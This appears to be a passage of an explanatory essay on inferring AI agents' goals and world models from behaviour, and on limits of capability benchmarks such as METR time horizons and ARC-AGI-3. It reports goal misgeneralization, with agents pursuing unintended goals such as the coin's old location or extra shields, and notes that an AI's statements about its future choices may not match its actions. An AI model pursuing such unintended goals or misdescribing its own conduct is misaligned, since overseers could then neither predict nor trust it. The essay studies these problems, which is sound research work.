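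*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) lists several other approaches, including editing a network's learned concepts and considering more than one possible goal. Armstrong and colleagues used the second approach for CoinRun. With their method, ACE, they collected images from 50 new levels without any rewards and produced two candidate goals that both fitted the original training. A person could then pick the right one by comparing two pictures.

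After 100,000 more steps of training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels. When it instead pursued the average of the two candidate goals, with no human choice, it collected the coin in 65.4 per cent. The further training was so short compared with the original 200 million steps that the agent probably already had most of the skill it needed. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check these results.

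Another approach relies on the agent's model. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents plan by proposing targets, and a separate component rejects bad ones. To judge whether a target is feasible, this component must model what the agent can reach and how. The paper argues that agents that make fewer mistakes about feasibility should be less likely to lose their competence or apply it to the wrong goal.

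Designers would also like to predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes an experiment with 108 agents. Brown and Young trained each agent to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and used some of its choices to give each object a score. In 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

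The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Brown and Young could also predict an agent's preferences quite accurately from its training history, using a simple model with a few variables. But their agents' choices tended to depend more on shape than colour, whereas the choice of the agent that picked the yellow gem depended more on colour, so predictions from one set of mazes may not hold in another. The consistent scores also don't show that the agents plan, since a steady attraction to certain shapes would produce the same scores.

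### A wrong goal or a wrong belief?

One of Shah and colleagues' games shows why it may be hard to tell a good model with a bad goal from a bad model. An agent earns points for collecting apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Some agents were trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

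Shah and colleagues conclude that these agents had learned to value shields as well as apples. But an agent that correctly valued only apples would do the same if its model of the environment was wrong and it expected more monsters to appear.

Richens and colleagues describe how an agent's goal, its model of the environment and its policy are related. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and the model recovery theorem derives a model from a policy and a goal. Each derivation requires knowing two of the three, but someone who has only watched an agent's behaviour knows only the policy.

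They also give a version of the theorem about what an agent believes. Let M be the agent's own model of the environment, which may be wrong. Instead of requiring the agent to do well in reality, this version requires it to do well according to M. For every goal ψ up to some depth, its policy π must satisfy

P_M(ψ | π) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P_M(ψ | π′),

where P_M(ψ | π) is the chance of success that M predicts for the agent's policy, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. The rest of the theorem is unchanged, but the observer now recovers the agent's beliefs M instead of the real transition function. The agent doesn't have to plan perfectly by its own lights, because δ can be greater than zero. But the condition assumes that the agent has a model, so nobody can use this version to prove that it has one.

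Suppose the dispatcher asks a courier to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" arrivals at the island in ten left turns at the market. The courier switches to "at most k" at k = 7, so the dispatcher concludes that she thinks the drawbridge is down 70 per cent of the time, when it is actually down 30 per cent of the time. But she may know the true figure and have misunderstood the goal, counting arrivals at the quay instead. Since the van reaches the quay 70 per cent of the time, she would give the same answer at every k as a courier who understood the goal but thought the drawbridge was down 70 per cent of the time.

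The dispatcher can infer the courier's beliefs from these answers only if he knows which goal she is pursuing. To find out her goal, he could send her to the island with a parcel and see where she unloads it. If she is wrong only about the bridge, she won't unload it at the quay.

The original theorem avoids this confusion because it requires success at the stated goals in the real city. At k = 6, this courier chooses "more than 6" arrivals at the island, which has about a 1 per cent chance, over "at most 6", which has a 99 per cent chance. Her failure rate is far too high for the theorem to be useful, whether she has the wrong goal or the wrong belief.

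Behavior that looks incompetent can also be reasonable given an agent's mistaken beliefs. If the right-presser believed that each push had a good chance of shifting the crate, pressing right might be its best way to the coin. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) applies this idea to people, whose apparently poor choices may be nearly optimal given their mistaken beliefs about what their actions do. In simulations and a study with 12 people, inferring these beliefs made inferences about people's intentions more accurate.

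*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) and *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) infer an agent's reward and beliefs together. Both methods correctly recovered the rewards and beliefs of simulated agents. They could do this because they assume that an agent acts rationally given its beliefs and search only a limited range of rewards and beliefs.

An agent's goal can be ambiguous even to an observer who knows what the agent believes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of this ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is unavoidable but mostly harmless, since, for example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Experimental ambiguity arises when two really different rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments the observer has seen,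 as "get the coin" and "reach the right end" do in the original corridor. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who chooses the environments well can eliminate experimental ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise from the same ambiguity, when only the test situations distinguish the two goals.

Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without some such assumption, no choice of environments is enough to identify the agent's reward. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes any biases and false beliefs. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward. The end-seeker would behave the same way in every corridor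 if it wanted to reach the right end and planned well, or if it wanted to avoid the right end and always chose the worst possible plan.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, so its complexity gives little reason to reject it. A programmer can turn the first into the second by reversing the reward and telling the planner to minimize it. Some of the simplest explanations are even less plausible, such as a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. These results depend partly on what counts as a reasonable programming language, which remains an open question. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about the agent's reward or planner that no amount of behaviour can establish.

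Engineers studying an AI system have more evidence than its behaviour. They know the reward it was trained on, which makes some combinations of planner and reward much more plausible than others. They can also examine its network, as Langosco and colleagues did when they found that the CoinRun agent gave its highest value to the place where the coin used to be.

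## Predicting capabilities from success on limited tasks

Suppose a courier has made 300 hospital deliveries without a failure. If tomorrow's trip is like the others, and failures are independent, an observer can be 95 per cent confident that she fails on fewer than one trip in a hundred, without knowing how she does it. But to predict whether she could reach the airport, or the hospital after a flood, he has to assume something about what produced her record. Predicting what an AI system will do outside its tests requires the same kind of assumption.

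### From a few simple tasks to any task

The proof of the model recovery theorem uses only a small fraction of all possible goals, each a simple either-or choice. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent can't master certain sets of simple tasks without learning enough, in principle, to do any other task. They offer this as an explanation of emergent capabilities, which are abilities an AI system shows without specific training. Varied training tasks force the system to learn a model, which then supports tasks it was never trained on. They extend the idea to evolution, arguing that an animal that had to get such choices right the first time, because a mistake could kill it, would need a model that could also support more elaborate reasoning.

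How much this predicts depends on which simple tasks the agent has mastered. The proof requires separate goals for every transition. Nobody chose the training tasks of current AI systems to meet that requirement, so those tasks may leave gaps like the storeroom that the robot never entered. "Any task" means any task in the same environment, so the claim doesn't extend to a different city.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that if general competence requires an accurate world model, training a general agent is at least as hard as learning how the world works, which is difficult because the world is complex and data are limited. They expect reliable long-range competence only in domains whose dynamics an agent can feasibly learn. In other domains, the agent would have to keep learning as it acts, and it could learn only as fast as it can interact with the world.

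The obstacle is odds that the agent has had no opportunity to learn. Randomness alone isn't an obstacle, because the theorem compares an agent only with the best possible one. The limit also applies only to agents competent across the whole range of goals. A system could write excellent software while knowing nothing about the weather, so the argument gives no reason to think any particular capability is out of reach.

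### What an observer can rule out after a change

The causal model theorem implies that an agent that copes with enough announced changes to its environment must know the environment's causal structure. Usually, though, an observer has a record of the agent's behaviour under one set of conditions and wants to predict what it will do under another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much such a record can reveal about the agent's behaviour under the new conditions.

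They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model and chooses the decision with the highest expected payoff according to that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the original environment. The observer can't see the model but has unlimited data on the agent's decisions, their results and the payoffs, with every decision tried at least sometimes.

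In the original environment, an observer can work out the best decision themselves, so they know what the agent will choose. After the environment changes, models that agreed about the original may disagree. The observer can then rule out a decision only if some other decision is better under every model that fits the record.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. During training, 40 per cent of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at that level.

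The drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent who were at that level anyway, so the record shows what each treatment does for them, but not for the other 60 per cent. In one model that fits the record, treatment A would work for 80 per cent of all patients after the change and treatment B for 20 per cent. In another that fits equally well, A would work for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent.

The smallest advantage that A could have over B, in any model that fits, is

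P_A(level, success) + P_B(level, failure) − 1.

P_A(level, success) is the proportion of patients on treatment A who have that blood pressure and recover, here 0.4. P_B(level, failure) is the proportion on treatment B who have that blood pressure and don't recover, here 0.2. The result, −0.4, is A's advantage in the worst case, where A fails for everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes and B works for all of them. In the best case, A's advantage is 0.8. The record is therefore consistent with the AI preferring either treatment.

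The same formula gives a useful prediction if the new condition was more common in training. The table keeps the treatments equally effective at that blood pressure and varies only how many patients had it.

| Patients already at that level | Smallest advantage of A | Largest advantage of A | Can the observer rule out B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.40 | 0.80 | no |
| 60% | −0.10 | 0.70 | no |
| 70% | 0.05 | 0.65 | yes |
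| 90% | 0.35 | 0.55 | yes |

With these treatments, the observer can rule out B if more than two thirds of patients were already at that level. If A's success rate at that level were only 10 percentage points higher than B's, the share of patients there would have to be about 91 per cent. Even if A always worked there and B never did, the share would have to be more than half. In examples like this, the observer can predict the agent's choice in a new situation only if that situation was already common in the old one.

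Records from several environments narrow the range of decisions the agent might make. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, no record can rule out any decision.

They also relax their assumptions by letting the AI's beliefs about the original environment be slightly wrong, so that the probability of any event is off by up to 0.1. In the 90 per cent case, A's guaranteed advantage then falls from 0.35 to 0.15, but the observer can still rule out B.

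A mistaken goal weakens the observer's predictions more. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that pursues its own idea of recovery, and suppose that it counts at least 90 per cent of recoveries by the intended measure as successes. A's smallest possible advantage is then 0.9 × P_A(level, success) − 1. This is never above zero, so the observer can't rule out B in any row of the table. The assumption covers only real recoveries, so the AI might also count every failure as a success. If we add that it counts at most a tenth of failures as successes, A's smallest possible advantage in the 90 per cent case is about 0.2, and the observer can rule out B again. Training with the coin always at the end of the level leaves a similar gap, because it never shows how the agent values reaching the end without the coin.

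These results don't cover systems with feedback. Bellot and colleagues also exclude what an AI might say about its own future choices, since its words may not match its actions.

### Having a model and planning with it

Bellot and colleagues' agent always finds the best decision according to its model, which can be the hard part in practice. A dispatcher with a perfect map who wants the shortest route through 20 addresses has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders to compare. A beginner can learn how every chess piece moves in an afternoon and still lose for years. Richens and colleagues leave out the work of finding a good decision when they write that a model is enough for any task in principle.

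*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents perform when given an accurate world model. Nine models that process both images and text played two grid games, moved through simulated rooms and handled objects with a robot arm. They could try any action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it in the real one. The table shows average success over the four tasks for five of the nine models.

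| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator available | Cases in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | almost 100% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available, and only the two GPT-5 models did better. When agents had to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task. Agents often repeated the same actions, or kept revising their plans without making progress.

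The procedure may explain some of this, since Qian and colleagues report that each simulated action used up one of the agent's limited steps. The simulator did help in places, raising GPT-5's success on a game about crossing a frozen lake from 77 to 89 per cent. The study included no Claude or Gemini models and nothing newer than GPT-5, so it doesn't describe the leading systems of late 2026. But it does show that an agent can have access to accurate information about its environment and gain almost nothing from it. An observer who recovered a world model from a system's behaviour would therefore still have to test whether the system could plan with it.

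### Long tasks that need little planning

Conversely, an agent that succeeds at a long task may not have planned far ahead. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) examined 155 environments commonly used to test reinforcement learning, including Atari games and grid worlds, with lengths between 10 and 200 steps. They enumerated every state and calculated the value of each action under a random policy, which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes the action once and then acts at random until the end.

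In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking the action with the highest such value was already optimal. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Suppose a courier passes ten junctions, each with one correct turn and one wrong one. The dispatcher pays her £1 for every correct turn, but only at the end of the trip. If she gets the first turn correct and then drives at random, she earns £5.50 on average. If she gets it wrong, she earns £4.50. She can learn which first turn is better from a few random trips, without having to think about how the ten choices fit together.

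Now suppose the dispatcher pays her only if all ten turns are correct. The correct first turn still has the higher value, but only 1 in 512 random trips that start with it succeeds, so she may need hundreds of trips to notice the difference.

Laidlaw and colleagues combine both kinds of difficulty in the effective horizon,

H = k + log_A m,

using whichever k makes H smallest. A is the number of actions available at each step. The agent tries every possible sequence of k actions and follows each with m random continuations, where m is the smallest number that gives it at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With k = 1, H is at most 4 when the dispatcher pays for each turn, and about 9 when she has to get all ten right. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2.

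Choosing by these values takes one step but isn't myopic in the sense of the single-step theorem, because the values already include every later reward. The agent needs only an estimate of each action's value for one particular reward function, so it doesn't have to predict the next state or compare long plans. If the reward function changes, those estimates may be useless, whereas a model of the environment would still be accurate.

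All 155 environments were deterministic. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added a 25 per cent chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. In more than half of the altered environments, the one-step choice still achieved at least 95 per cent of the best possible return. The two studies show that many standard tests, even long ones, can't distinguish an agent that plans from one that doesn't. Neither study shows that PPO makes one-step choices internally.

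### How long a task current systems can complete

The best-known measure of current systems is also based on length. METR, a research organisation, estimates a system's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long human experts take to complete a task. A system with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. METR runs each system about eight times on every task and fits a curve that relates its success to the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

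*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It attributes the growth in time horizons since 2019 mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. By May 2026, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

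METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because a system that solves almost all of them has too few failures to show the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Estimates below 16 hours were already very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

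The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Extending the same curve to 95 per cent gives just under two minutes, though this figure is rough because there are few data that far out. It still supports Marcus's complaint, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that meeting a 50 per cent standard is little evidence of reliability.

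METR's tasks come from software engineering and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls this an important limitation because AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have a penalty for mistakes.

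The last of these matters most for what a system has to know. A system that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again, like the driver with no deadline, who didn't need to know any of the odds. A task that allows retries can take an expert 16 hours and still require only a rough idea of what each action will do. We therefore can't use a time horizon as the goal depth in the model recovery theorem to calculate how accurate a system's model must be.

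Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He argues that systems can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than estimated, and that the gap is growing. The usage data may partly reflect which tasks people choose to hand over, not just what the systems can do. Still, we would expect such a gap if success on tidy, forgiving tasks carried over only partly to messy ones.

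### Environments the system has never seen

The ARC Prize Foundation designed a test of the opposite kind. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a system enters small game-like environments without instructions. It has to act to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the best AI score at release was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6.

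In September 2026, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on its Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions, and the foundation treats the Standard one as the fair basis for comparing models. The same model scored 99.9 per cent that day on another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material a model has in view as it works. A low score can therefore be due to the software around a model, so failing a test is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

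If the foundation kept these particular environments hidden, Astra can't have learned them in advance and must have worked out a good deal about each one during the test. ARC-AGI-3 gives evidence of how well a system learns a new environment, whereas the model recovery theorem covers only what an agent already knows about one. But this type of game had been public since March, so developers could have trained their models on similar games. A system can also win a game without learning the parts of it that don't affect winning.

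*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier et al., 2025) introduced AutumnBench, which tests more directly for a world model. An agent first explores a grid world with no reward and without knowing what it will be asked later. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a sequence of events, plan how to reach a goal, or detect that the rules have changed. An agent that learned only how to win would have no advantage, and the separate tasks help distinguish poor knowledge from poor planning. Across 43 environments, 517 people did better than three leading AI models from 2025, and giving the models more computing power helped only in some environments. The gap may have changed since then as much as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 did.

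### Broad models or wide coverage

These results could mean that current systems have broad world models. The systems complete long programming tasks, recover from their own errors and can now learn games they have never seen. A world model that serves many goals would explain all of this, and Richens and colleagues describe how varied training could produce one. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are the best evidence for this interpretation, because a system can't memorise the solution to an unseen game.

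On the other reading, the systems have trained on so many kinds of task that most tests resemble one of them. They would be like a courier who has memorised thousands of routes and can join parts of them together, but has no map. METR's results fit this reading well, because when a program can score a task automatically, developers can also train systems on large numbers of similar tasks. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 within six months fits both readings, since it could come from better general learning or from training on similar games.

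Both readings predict success on tasks like those in the tests, so the choice between them matters only for other kinds of tasks. To tell which reading is right, testers would have to keep the environment the same and change what they ask of the system. Experimenters did this when they forced detours on the taxi networks and asked the orbit network about forces. With a software agent, testers could interrupt it halfway through a task and alter its files, or ask it to predict the effects of commands that its task doesn't require.

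Testers could also tell the system that a rule has changed, for example that a familiar command now deletes a file instead of copying it. A system with a world model should adjust every plan that involves the command, including unusual ones, while a system that relies on practised routines should adjust in only some situations.

A system's mistakes can also indicate whether it has a single world model. A courier who wrongly believes that the drawbridge is down half the time will make errors consistent with that belief, whether she is betting on arrivals, choosing a route or loading her van. If a system's errors about the same fact contradict each other from task to task, it probably has no single model. GPT-4's answers to the seating puzzles showed this pattern.

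The most direct test would compare tasks that are equally long and equally hard for people but differ in how closely they resemble the training data. If success depended mainly on how well the training data covered a task, it would fall steadily as tasks became less similar to that data. It would fall much less if the agent had a broad world model, at least in environments whose workings the agent had been able to learn. Only someone who knows what is in the training data can measure how similar the tasks are to it, so outside testers would need the developers' help.
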